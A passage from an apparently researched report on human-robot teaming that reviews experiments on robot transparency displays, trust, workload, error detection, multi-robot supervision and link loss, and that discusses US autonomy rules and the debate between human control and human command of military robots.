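| Performance, all 66 people | 24% | 16% | 20% | 0.37 |
| Situation awareness, all 66 people | 19% | 9.7% | 20% | 0.64 |
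| Situation awareness, 28 people with low first scores | 72% | 22% | 42% | 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. If the three reviews worked equally well, chance would produce performance differences at least this large in about 37 of 100 such experiments.

Dallas and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the VSI improved awareness more than the other reviews did. The main comparison doesn't support this, since people who only listened to the experimenter improved by 20% and those who used the VSI improved by 19%. The claim fits only the 28 people whose first awareness score was below average. Later in the paper, the researchers call that result only a trend and say the VSI's extra features brought no substantial benefit.

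The experiment also can't show that the reviews were equally good, because individual results varied so much. Awareness was 9 percentage points higher with the VSI than with the recording. If each group had 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −15 to +34, so the VSI could have been much better than a recording or somewhat worse.

### The people who started with low scores

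The 72% improvement is the most promising result for the VSI, and replays may well help most when people have misunderstood the robots. But there are other explanations for at least part of the improvement.

People who score low on a first test partly through bad luck, such as a few wrong guesses, tend to do better the next time regardless of what happens in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, should raise low scores in all three groups. It can't by itself explain why one group improved more, but the groups averaged only about nine people, so one could easily have started with more unlucky guessers than another.

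Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. A six-point gain is a 60% improvement for someone who starts at 10 points, but a 30% improvement for someone who starts at 20. Comparing second scores while adjusting for first scores would avoid this problem.

The result for low scorers suggests that people who already understood the robots well gained little from the VSI, and some may have done worse. Suppose 22 people used the VSI and seven of them started low. An average improvement of 19% across 22 people adds up to 418 percentage points, but seven improvements of 72% add up to 504, so the other 15 people would have got worse by about 6% on average. If five people started low, the other 17 would have improved by about 3% on average. Dallas and colleagues found no significant difference between the reviews for people who already understood the robots well either (p = 0.43).

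### Problems with the scores and tests

The study had no group that did both missions without a review, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge. People may therefore have improved because they had practised, or because the second map was easier. The second route was shorter, taking the robots 552 seconds to finish without stopping, compared with 783 seconds for the first.

The performance score is hard to interpret because it adds a time to a count. The time is how much longer the mission took than it would have without stops, so lower is better. The count is the number of correct flagging decisions minus the number of wrong ones, up to a maximum of four, so higher is better. If the researchers had simply added them, a worse performance could have received a higher score. Someone who was 200 seconds slow with no points would have scored 200, while someone who was 100 seconds slow with four points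 would have scored 104.

Dallas and colleagues treat a higher total as better, so they must have converted the time into points, but they don't state how. It is therefore unclear whether people became faster, flagged more accurately or both. The conversion also affects the percentages. A rise from 8.7 to 10.4 is an improvement of about 20%, but if the scale gave everyone ten extra points, the same 1.7-point rise would be only 9%. Reporting the time and the flagging score separately would solve both problems.

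The test of whether people improved between missions has a smaller inconsistency. Dallas and colleagues call it a paired test, which compares each person's second score with their first. With 66 people, a paired test has 65 degrees of freedom, but they report 130, the number for an unpaired test, which treats the scores as coming from 132 different people.

If they did use an unpaired test, they probably underestimated the evidence that awareness improved. They report a t-value of 1.96, which is borderline significant. If people's first and second scores were correlated at 0.5, a paired test would give about 2.8, which is clearly significant. This would strengthen the case that people improved, but not the case that the VSI caused the improvement.

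The group that started with higher awareness also has inconsistent numbers. The paper gives its size as 32, but the reported test implies 38, which is probably right because 28 and 38 add up to 66.

### States more than reasons

Even without these problems, the experiment would have been a limited test of whether a replay can explain a robot's decisions. The robots had little reasoning to explain because they followed the signs, always stopping at a stop sign, for example. The VSI's red highlighting marked the cause, but participants who watched the plain recording could see the same sign, and the experimenter explained the correct response to everyone. This may be why the three reviews produced similar results.

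The outlines mostly showed SAT level 1, the robot's current state. Showing level 2, its reasoning, would have been more useful for the flagging task, because the robots made real mistakes there. The VSI showed only whether an object had a flag. If a robot mistakenly flagged a blue van, the replay could have shown that the software classed it as yellow with 55% confidence because of glare.

The choice of clips may also have hidden a benefit. Participants reviewed their own missions, so someone who had handled all four events correctly had few mistakes to learn from, whichever review they had. Dallas and colleagues suggest standardising the reviews. If everyone reviewed the same recorded mission, with several robot errors that had different causes, the groups would be easier to compare. The second mission could include the same causes in new places, to test whether people step in sooner.

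### From the simulator to real buildings

A replay that improves awareness in a simulator may not improve performance in the real world. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers in two campus buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half worked in the real buildings and half in a virtual copy on a screen. They used alerts from the robots and video in a monitoring room to stop intruders and keep the servers from overheating.

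Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the real buildings and the virtual version. Better situation awareness was significantly associated with better performance only in the virtual version, for both intruders (p = 0.016) and overheating (p = 0.029).

The interviews suggest a reason. In the virtual buildings, participants often patrolled and tried to predict where the next problem would occur. In the real ones, they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and walked out when needed, so their results depended more on how quickly they could reach a server. The evidence is tentative, because each setting had only 14 people and the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Still, it means that a field test of a replay should measure what crews do on their next mission as well as how well they can answer questions about the robot.

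## Robot errors, trust and workload

Displays, stated reasons and replays can improve people's knowledge of a robot without helping them decide when to follow it and when to step in. Average trust scores are a poor measure of those decisions, because two crews can trust a robot equally but catch very different numbers of its errors.

### Equal trust, unequal decisions

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 routes the robot recommends are correct. Suppose two crews work with this robot using different displays, and each crew gives it an average trust score of 5 out of 7.

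| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both crews accept 80% of the recommendations, which matches the robot's reliability. But the crew with display A accepts 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so its choices are no better than random. It would make more correct decisions (80 out of 100) by accepting every recommendation. The crew with display B can usually tell which recommendations are wrong.

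Researchers can measure this ability with a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong recommendations people reject, and F is the share of right ones they reject. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For display A, H and F are both 20%, so d′ is zero. For display B, H is 80% and F is 5%, so d′ is about 2.5.

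### When the squad robot misread events

The third experiment with the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) tested how people respond when the robot makes mistakes (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2020; first published online in 2019). Participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. Each participant saw all four combinations of a reliable or unreliable robot with a simpler or fuller display.

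Both displays showed what the robot was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. The fuller display added the logic behind those reasons. The experiment therefore compared two levels of explanation, and can't show what would have happened without any.

The robot's reliability affected trust, but neither reliability nor the display affected target detection, workload or situation awareness. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that participants who saw the robot make an error rated its reliability lower, even if it made no further mistakes and whether or not it shared its underlying logic. Those ratings recovered slowly, but participants' confidence in their own ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. Participants also trusted the robot less and rated the unreliable robot as less likable, intelligent and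 safe.

The laboratory compares these people with participants who never saw an error, but in Wright and colleagues' design everyone eventually watched the unreliable robot. The comparison may cover only the trials before a participant first saw an error, in which case the order of the trials could have affected the result.

A lasting drop in trust after one mistake can be reasonable, because a careful observer would also lower their estimate of the robot's reliability for a long time. Suppose an observer starts by treating every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the robot then handles k of n events correctly, their best estimate of its reliability is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The table also gives the standard deviation, which measures how unsure they should be.

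| | No errors seen | One error seen |
|---|---|---|
| After 9 events | 91% ± 8 points | 82% ± 11 points |
| After 29 events | 97% ± 3 points | 94% ± 4 points |

The observer who saw an error should still give a lower estimate 20 events later and be less sure of it. Participants' ratings moved in the same directions, but whether they moved by the right amount depends on how often the robot actually failed.

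An explanation could have benefits that one overall rating would miss. A leader who knows that the robot misread an event because of glare should trust it less in low sun but no less under cloud. Participants who understood the cause might have given the same overall rating as those who didn't, despite having a much better idea of when to expect the next mistake.

Sharing the underlying logic increased trust in one case, when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Julia Wright, who led the study, suggested that detailed information might offset some of the effects of unreliability in particular tasks. But more trust in an unreliable robot helps only if people had trusted it too little. Participants had no way to stop the robot, so the experiment could not show whether those who trusted it more would have missed more of its errors.

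### Trust and performance can move separately

Other research also links trust more closely to a robot's performance than to its explanations. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that pooled 142 studies with 7,458 participants. Trust had a correlation of 0.60 with the robot's performance (36% of the variation in trust) and 0.45 with its attributes (20%). The attributes include predictability and humanlike features as well as transparency, so the second correlation doesn't isolate the effect of transparency.

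Transparency can help people reach correct decisions faster without changing their trust, so measuring trust alone can miss its benefits. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted more reliable automation more (an average score of 3.14, compared with 2.30), but greater transparency made no difference to trust. People did reach a correct decision sooner with high transparency, in an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0 seconds with medium transparency (p < 0.001).

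Trust can also change without a clear change in performance. *When robots reshape teams* compared search-and-rescue teams with and without a robot. Mission commanders trusted the navigator less in teams with a robot (p = 0.01). Teams with a robot found an average of 4.21 victims, compared with 4.72 for teams without one, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

In other settings, transparency does raise trust. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* found that people trusted and accepted a robot more when its behaviour was explainable or legible. These ratings matter to an army that wants its robots to be used, but they don't show whether soldiers would use the robots correctly.

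### What 17 experiments found

The broadest evidence on awareness, workload and performance together comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir. They searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and January 2021. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria, and slightly more than half of those were military.

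Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness. Five reported some improvement with greater transparency, and four found none. The results also depended on the measure. In one experiment on helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, awareness improved when measured with SAGAT but not when participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire.

Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. The others that reported a result found no change or a reduction. Performance often improved, but this depended on the participants' job:

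| Participants' job | Studies | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | No change | Usually better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones |
| Supervise it and take over when needed | 5 | Often lower | Often better, with exceptions |
| Only monitor it | 6 | Mixed | Rarely measured |

A squad leader who can redirect or stop a robot is doing one of the first two jobs, where the results are most encouraging. But by the review's descriptions, only about five of the 17 studies focused on a ground robot. In three of those, all ASM studies, people only monitored the robot. In the fourth, participants put a robot back on its track when it strayed, and in the fifth, they helped a soldier's robotic teammate decide where to go. Two more studies included land vehicles in a mixed fleet defending a base.

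The findings on ground robots are weaker than the overall pattern. Of the three ASM studies and the track study, only one found better awareness. The two studies that reported higher workload were also about ground robots. In one, people looked at the ASM's display for longer when it showed more information, though this may simply mean that they were using the information. In the other, people supervising the robot on the track reported more work, which the researchers attributed to reading more text.

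Most participants were also not experts. Twelve studies used students or other members of the public, and only four used people who did the job, among whom the review counts ordinary drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

### Why later reviews disagree

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled many more experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, they covered 89 experiments and found that transparency reduced errors, sped up work and improved awareness, but may have increased over-reliance when the automation was wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes the gain in accuracy as large and the gain in speed as medium, and reports that people depended on the automation more.

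A display can make a crew more accurate overall while also making it over-rely more on the robot. Suppose that with a new display, a crew accepts 72 of 80 right recommendations instead of 56, but rejects only 8 of 20 wrong ones instead of 10. The crew now makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 66, but misses two more of the robot's errors. That may be acceptable if a wrong route wastes a few minutes, but not if it leads into a minefield.

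A smaller meta-analysis reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) identified 46 eligible experiments and found little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a universal principle. One analysis pooled ten comparable studies, which, according to Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because ten small studies can miss a real benefit.

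Rajabiyazdi had also run an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning system. The students saw which measurements had influenced the system's answer, the rules it had followed, or both. None of these explanations clearly improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the system.

The two meta-analyses differ in which studies they treat as comparable. Combining many kinds of display gives a more precise average, but that average may not apply to a particular display. Suppose transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects are normally distributed, about 27% of transparent displays would make performance worse.

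Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the studies for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Some experiments reported too little data to include. If null results were more likely to be missing, the true average effect would be smaller than the pooled figures.

More recent work has broadened the research but has not settled this disagreement. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025. They recommend transparency cues that help people rely on a system correctly without adding to their burden, and they call for studies that follow teams over time and in real settings. They did not score the quality of individual studies because the methods varied so much, so their recommendations don't include an estimate of how much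 a given cue helps.

### Whether information costs attention

A recent US Army experiment provides the strongest evidence that extra information can do harm. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators on a computer task with four simultaneous jobs. Software estimated their workload and could take over part of the task. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in only some sessions. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the software took it.

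The transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002) and made the aviators worse at monitoring the system. They understood and predicted the situation better when the display left out the transparency information (p = 0.005). Transparency did not significantly change trust (p = 0.098). Trust depended mainly on the handover, and aviators relied on the automation more appropriately when they had agreed to the handover.

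Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanation by default and showing it on request or during selected phases of a mission. Their experiment compared displays with and without the explanation, so it did not test this recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues tested adjustable transparency and found it no better than a fixed setting.

Other experiments have found that more information can reduce workload. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately when it was more transparent. They also decided faster, reported lower workload and trusted the automation more. Information about the automation's confidence did not help them, although confidence percentages helped people work with the reconnaissance robot in Wang and colleagues' study.

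Part of the difference may come from how often people need the information. Suppose a leader takes 2 seconds to check a plain display, but sometimes has to make a 12-second radio call to find out why the robot has turned. A display that includes the reason takes 4 seconds to check and makes the call unnecessary. This fuller display saves time on average only if the leader needs the reason in more than one check out of six. If the leader needs it in a quarter of checks, the plain display takes an average of 5 seconds per check, compared with 3.2 seconds if the leader needs it in a tenth.

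People deciding whether to accept a plan need the reasons nearly every time, whereas an aviator doing four jobs at once may seldom need to know why the software has taken over one of them. Both sets of results could therefore be right, although neither experiment measured how often people needed the information.

Where the information appears may matter too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson in a nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators in the first two saw information about the automation beside the equipment it controlled, along with some dedicated displays and spoken messages. The operators found the task less complex and responded faster to faults. In the third, separate displays described an automated agent that ran the whole plant.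 Operators' workload and awareness did not change, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant.

The separate displays may have drawn operators' attention away from the plant. But the automation had also changed, from software that controlled individual components to an agent that controlled everything, so the layout may not be the cause. A direct test would compare two locations for the same information about the same robot, such as beside its icon on the map and on a second screen.

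Simulators may also underestimate workload in the field. In the server-guarding experiment by Dallas and colleagues, workload did not differ significantly overall between the real and virtual buildings, but it was higher in the real ones on the final trial (p = 0.046). People in the real buildings had to hurry between rooms, while those in the virtual ones described more mental work. Two tasks can therefore get similar scores on a questionnaire that combines physical and mental demand, even though a display would help with only one of them.

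### Counting the errors people catch

An experiment could separate the effort of reading a robot's display from the benefit of understanding the robot. Participants would supervise a robot that sometimes fails, with the power to stop it, while doing a second job such as watching for threats. If the extra information takes too much attention, people with a fuller display should catch fewer robot errors or miss more threats than people with a simpler one as the second job gets harder. If a good design avoids this problem, they should catch at least as many errors without neglecting the second job.

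The most important measure is the share of robot errors that people catch. It needs more data than a trust score because reliable robots seldom fail. If people catch 16 out of 20 errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. A robot that is right 98% of the time would take 1,000 decisions, on average, to make 20 errors.

Researchers can make a robot fail more often, but this changes how people treat it. The ASM's mistakes had a lasting effect on people's ratings, so someone who has just seen three errors may watch more closely than a soldier who has seen none all month. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the underlying problem an automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene when necessary. A realistic test would therefore give extra weight to the first error after a long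 period without any. Each participant can encounter only one such error, so the test would need many participants.

A drop in how often people check the robot could be a sign of complacency before an error reveals it. It could also mean that the display had already given them the information they needed, so researchers still need some errors to tell the two apart. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, studied how often operators verified automated advice, as well as the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

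A takeover that comes too late to stop the robot safely should count as a missed error. For example, if a robot moving at one metre per second is 12 metres from a ditch and needs 2 metres to stop, the leader has 10 seconds to notice the problem and take over.

Average takeover times can be misleading if they include only the errors people caught. Suppose a robot heads for a ditch 20 times with each of two displays. With a plain display, people catch eight errors, each after 4 seconds. With a detailed one, they catch the same eight after 4 seconds and another eight after 9 seconds. The average time rises from 4 to 6.5 seconds, although people keep the robot out of the ditch twice as often. The share of errors caught before the deadline would show this improvement, rising from 40% to 80%.

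A test should also count how often people correctly leave the robot alone. This is easy when the robot is driving straight down a clear road, so a better test uses decisions that are right but look wrong, such as turning away from the farmhouse to avoid soft ground. A display that shows the robot's reason should reduce needless stops in these cases without reducing the number of errors people catch.

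Some needless stops are acceptable, however. A leader should step in when the expected loss from doing nothing is greater than the expected loss from stopping a robot that is right. If p is the chance that the robot is wrong, the threshold is:

p = cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed error)

If a needless stop delays the crew by 2 minutes and a missed error delays it by 38, the leader should intervene whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, even though most of those stops may turn out to be unnecessary. If a missed error also causes a delay of only 2 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. Researchers therefore have to specify how much harm each mistake does before they can judge whether a crew intervened too often.

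## Overseeing several robots in the field

People who oversee several robots have to divide their attention, and two robots may request help at once. A leader who has 10 seconds to keep one robot out of a ditch may be looking at another robot the whole time. If several people share the robots, one of them can also redirect a robot without the other people knowing.

### How many robots one person can attend to

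Suppose each robot needs a person's attention for a time A and then works alone for a time L. The most robots that one person can attend to is:

N = (A + L) ÷ A

If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 150 seconds, one person can oversee six robots, because they can help the other five in those 150 seconds.

The display affects A. Suppose the person spends 20 of the 30 seconds working out why the robot has stopped and 10 seconds responding. If the display shows the reason and cuts the first step to 5 seconds, A falls to 15 seconds and N rises to 11 robots. If a confusing display lengthens that step to 35 seconds, A rises to 45 seconds and the person can manage only four robots.

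Even six is optimistic, since the formula assumes the robots take turns. If requests come at random, each of the other five robots has a one-in-six chance of needing attention when one requests help. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. With four robots in total, it is 42%. Both figures would be higher in practice, because a robot that has to wait still needs help when the next request comes.

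A list of robots' requests should put the most urgent first, not the oldest. A robot 20 seconds from a ditch needs help before one waiting for someone to confirm a photograph. Giving one order to a whole group also saves attention, as in the West Point pilot, where one waypoint moved four robots.

### Search missions with and without an operator's directions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which one person could manage four to eight partly autonomous robots. The study measured what such a person adds. It used the format of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors.

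The study covers 16 real missions totalling 10 hours. Four were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 were half-hour runs in a controlled comparison at a test site in Brisbane. There, two expert operators each supervised three or four ground robots, some tracked and some four-legged, on three courses with 16 hidden objects. On each course, each operator did one mission in which they could direct the robots, then one in which they could not.

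The operator saw a map that the robots built as they went and a list of possible finds, each with a photograph and a location. In the directed missions, the operator could drive a robot, give it a waypoint, or mark an area as a priority and let the robots divide the work. In the other missions, safety staff still followed each robot with an emergency stop, and the operator had to confirm every find because the robots raised many false alarms.

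| Total for six missions | Operator could direct the robots | Operator could not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found (out of 96) | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Most of the difference in finds came from one pair of missions, in which the directed robots found 14 objects and the others found seven. An added obstacle had left a narrow gap, and the robots made little progress there without help. In three of the six pairs the scores were equal. (The lists for each mission give only 79 finds without directions. The total of 81 seems to include two that the operator confirmed after time ran out.)

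Operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Mostly they sent robots to promising areas or past difficult places. They also caught things the robots' software missed. In the cave runs, operators identified two of the 16 finds by inspecting the map themselves. When directing the robots, operators reported significantly higher mental demand and effort, and they took longer to look at new finds. Part of that delay may be due to the order of the missions, because operators already knew the course by the second one.

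In an interview, one operator said the display gave them no way of knowing that a robot had a motor fault until they checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved. The operator asked for alerts. If an operator checks each robot every three minutes, a robot that fails just after a check stands idle for almost three minutes, about a tenth of the mission.

The robots' intentions were sometimes unclear too, even to operators who had run about 100 missions. One operator wrongly expected the robots' chosen paths to leave too little time to cover the course. Another described robots getting stuck outdoors because the software treated the open space as a huge unexplored area. On an earlier cave run, operators who doubted the software took control and rolled the robots over, damaging them. Robinson and colleagues suggest that operators may have stepped in unnecessarily because the robots communicated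 too little about their errors and plans.

Both operators became more willing to leave the robots alone after watching them work. The study had only two participants, both experts on this system, so it can't show whether a new operator would also become more willing to leave the robots alone, or would do so too much.

### Two people sharing nine robots

Suppose a squad leader sends a robot to a farmhouse with water, and a medic redirects it to collect a casualty. The leader sees the robot turn away, assumes it has made a mistake, and sends it to the farmhouse again. If the software obeys the latest command, the robot abandons the casualty pickup, and the medic may not know.

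Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, built a tablet interface that followed this latest-command rule and tested what it should show. Eighteen students worked in pairs, sharing nine small real robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area, for up to eight points, and did this once with each of four displays:

- **None:** people could give commands but got no information back.
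- **Centre:** labels on the robots in view showed their task and direction, along with the other person's commands.
- **Edge:** panels round the screen listed every robot and object, flagged faults and logged the other person's last three commands. People could also lock an object to show that they meant to move it.
- **Both:** the labels and the panels together.

Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli repeated the test with 14 other students, who worked remotely with simulated robots (*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, 2021). The table ranks the displays from best to worst by participants' ratings.

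| Participants' ratings | Real robots, same room | Simulated robots, remote |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the teammate's intentions | Both, edge, centre, none | Both, centre, edge, none |
| Understanding what the robots were doing | Centre, edge, both, none | Both, centre, edge, none |
| Overall trust | Edge, both, then centre and none | Both, centre, edge, none |

The differences within each row were significant, and people in both experiments liked the combined display best. But those working with real robots understood them less well when the display showed both kinds of information than when it showed either alone. They had to walk around without bumping into the robots or each other, which left less attention for the screen. A squad's situation is closer to theirs than to that of a person at a desk.

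The displays made no significant difference to the points scored in either experiment (p = 0.135 and 0.328). The researchers suggest that practice hid any difference, since pairs generally did better in later games. With real robots, however, pairs that played without information after using other displays scored the same or worse, so the information may have helped. Neither paper reports how often one person overrode the other, which would be the most direct test of whether the locks and logs prevented clashes.

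Fourteen more students compared no communication, voice alone, the display alone, and voice and display together. The combination got the best ratings. Voice alone was better than the display alone for understanding a teammate's intentions, but the display was better for understanding the robots. Points again did not differ significantly, although the paper gives an identical test result for the remote display experiment, so one of the two may be a copying error.

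The squad leader's screen could label the robot "redirected by medic, 10:14, casualty" and show a confirmation prompt before the leader's command replaces the medic's. AugRE's labels already show who is controlling each robot. HORUS shows several robots on one miniature map, which could include similar labels.

### When one person's screen lags

Remote operators also have to cope with poor connections. In the second part of the remote study, 20 students first worked alone while the researchers varied the time between screen updates from 0 to 2.5 seconds. As the gaps grew, the students took longer to finish, waited longer between commands, and reported a higher workload. Two gave up at the longest gaps.

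The students then worked in ten pairs, using screens that updated every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. Pairs finished fastest when both had the fast screen and slowest when both had the slow one (p = 0.008). When only one person had the slow screen, that person reported less trust in the system (p = 0.013) and a poorer understanding of the robots (p = 0.021) than their partner. Understanding of the partner's actions and intentions didn't differ significantly, probably because the delay didn't affect their conversation.

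A person whose screen updates slowly may not realise that a teammate is seeing newer data. If two soldiers disagree about where a robot is, showing each of them how old the other's data is could settle it faster than arguing over the radio. A voice channel also helps if it keeps working when the data link slows, although Patel and colleagues didn't test a poor voice link.

Half of the 20 students wanted the quick screen for themselves even if their partner got the slow one. Five would have taken the slow one to spare their partner, four preferred equal conditions, and one liked the slow screen because it gave them time to think. A commander would do better to give the best link to whoever has to decide fastest.

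Gaps of 2.25 seconds are short for the field. The squad's robot in the earlier example sent its position only every five seconds, and a hill or a jammer can cut the link for minutes.

### Terrain and noise that the crew can't sense

Even a good link carries only what the robot's sensors measure. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports soldiers' feedback from an experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which crews inside one armoured vehicle controlled another remotely. The general in charge praised the map, which showed soldiers where they and the robots were, but the soldiers wanted a better sense of what was happening around the remote vehicle.

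The driver of a Humvee can feel it sinking into sand or tilting towards a rollover, while a remote operator sees only a picture. One sergeant asked for a downward view on slopes. The crews also couldn't hear the robot. If its fan starts rattling at an observation post, an enemy may hear it before the crew knows there is a problem.

Some of this information takes little bandwidth to send. A tilt sensor can supply the slope as a number. The software can detect sinking or skidding by comparing wheel speed with ground speed. If the wheels turn at one metre per second and the vehicle moves at 0.3, wheel slip is 70%. The robot could likewise send a noise level from its microphone instead of streaming sound. A leader who can't listen to four robots' audio feeds at once could still respond to an alert that one robot has become loud.

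Other information doesn't exist yet. An Army official at the experiment said that no sensor on the vehicles could distinguish a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. The squad's robot made its detour for the same reason. A display can't supply the missing depth, but it could label it "unknown" instead of giving a figure.

### What to show when a link fails

When the Wingman crews lost their link, the display showed the loss but not what to do next. The crews needed three more pieces of information.

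| What the display shows | Example | What the leader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | Last report 2 minutes ago | Whether to rely on the icon |
| Last known plan | Track by the wood, farmhouse at 14:20 | Where to meet or look for the robot |
| What the robot will do alone | Continue for 10 minutes, then return to the last place with a signal | Whether to wait or send someone |

The longer a robot has been silent, the larger the area its team may have to search. After two minutes of silence, a robot that moves at one metre per second could be anywhere within 120 metres of its last reported position, an area of about 4.5 hectares. If it is following its last known plan, it is somewhere on a 120-metre stretch of track. The map could show that stretch as a solid line, with a faint circle marking the larger area in case the robot has left the track.

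The tablet has to store the robot's instructions for a lost link beforehand, because the robot can't send them once the link has failed. The instructions also have to be specific, since "autonomous mode" could mean stopping, carrying on or turning back. A leader who guesses wrong may send soldiers across open ground to fetch a robot that is already on its way back.

The robots in the search missions could travel towards the base until they had exchanged data with it, and could also carry each other's data. This is useful underground, but reports of different ages can arrive together. One robot might deliver its own position from a second ago and another robot's from four minutes ago. Each robot's icon therefore needs its own timestamp, and a single "connected" light for the whole team would be misleading.

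### What US rules ask of the interface

The main US rule on these questions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed vehicles, and is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force.

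Status feedback is level 1 in the SAT model. The interface requirements don't specifically call for the robot's reasons, its predictions or the age of its data, though a crew might need all three to exercise judgement. The directive doesn't cover unarmed supply robots.

These requirements may soon change, if they haven't already. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Anyone designing to the 2023 wording should check for a newer version.

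### Control or command

International debate has centred on a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, trace it to two premises: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. To satisfy the second premise, the display has to make the situation clear and the person has to understand it.

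Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace control with command. They argue that control needs a steady link, which an enemy can cut, and that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. Armies already solve a similar problem with people by having a commander state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and letting subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. Commanding a robot requires different information than controlling it.

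| | Control | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | How the robot works and where it is unreliable | The robot's own restatement of its mission, options and limits |
| During the mission | What it is doing and about to do, in time to step in | Any departure from the plan beyond the agreed limits |
| After the mission | Who made each decision and what they knew | Which choices the robot made within its limits, and why |

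The restatement comes from existing practice. Madison and colleagues describe briefings in which subordinates repeat the commander's intent and explain their own plans, so that misunderstandings surface before anyone moves. If a robot repeated "go to the farmhouse" but named the wrong farmhouse, its human teammates could correct the mistake before it set off.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot tries to report this but has no link, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the robot is already partway through the detour.

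The story ends well, but it shows the weak point of the proposal. The order it quotes has no instruction for a lost link, so the commander couldn't have known whether the robot would wait at the tree or go round it. The commander approved the detour only after the robot had already chosen it. To do more than approve such decisions afterwards, the commander has to see before departure what the robot will do when it needs permission but has lost the link.

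The command and control camps are closer than their names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control need not mean remote driving, and their version of command still relies on limits, reports and a record of decisions. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses a phrase that could cover both, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The search missions were already closer to command, since the operators mostly set priorities and let the robots drive themselves.

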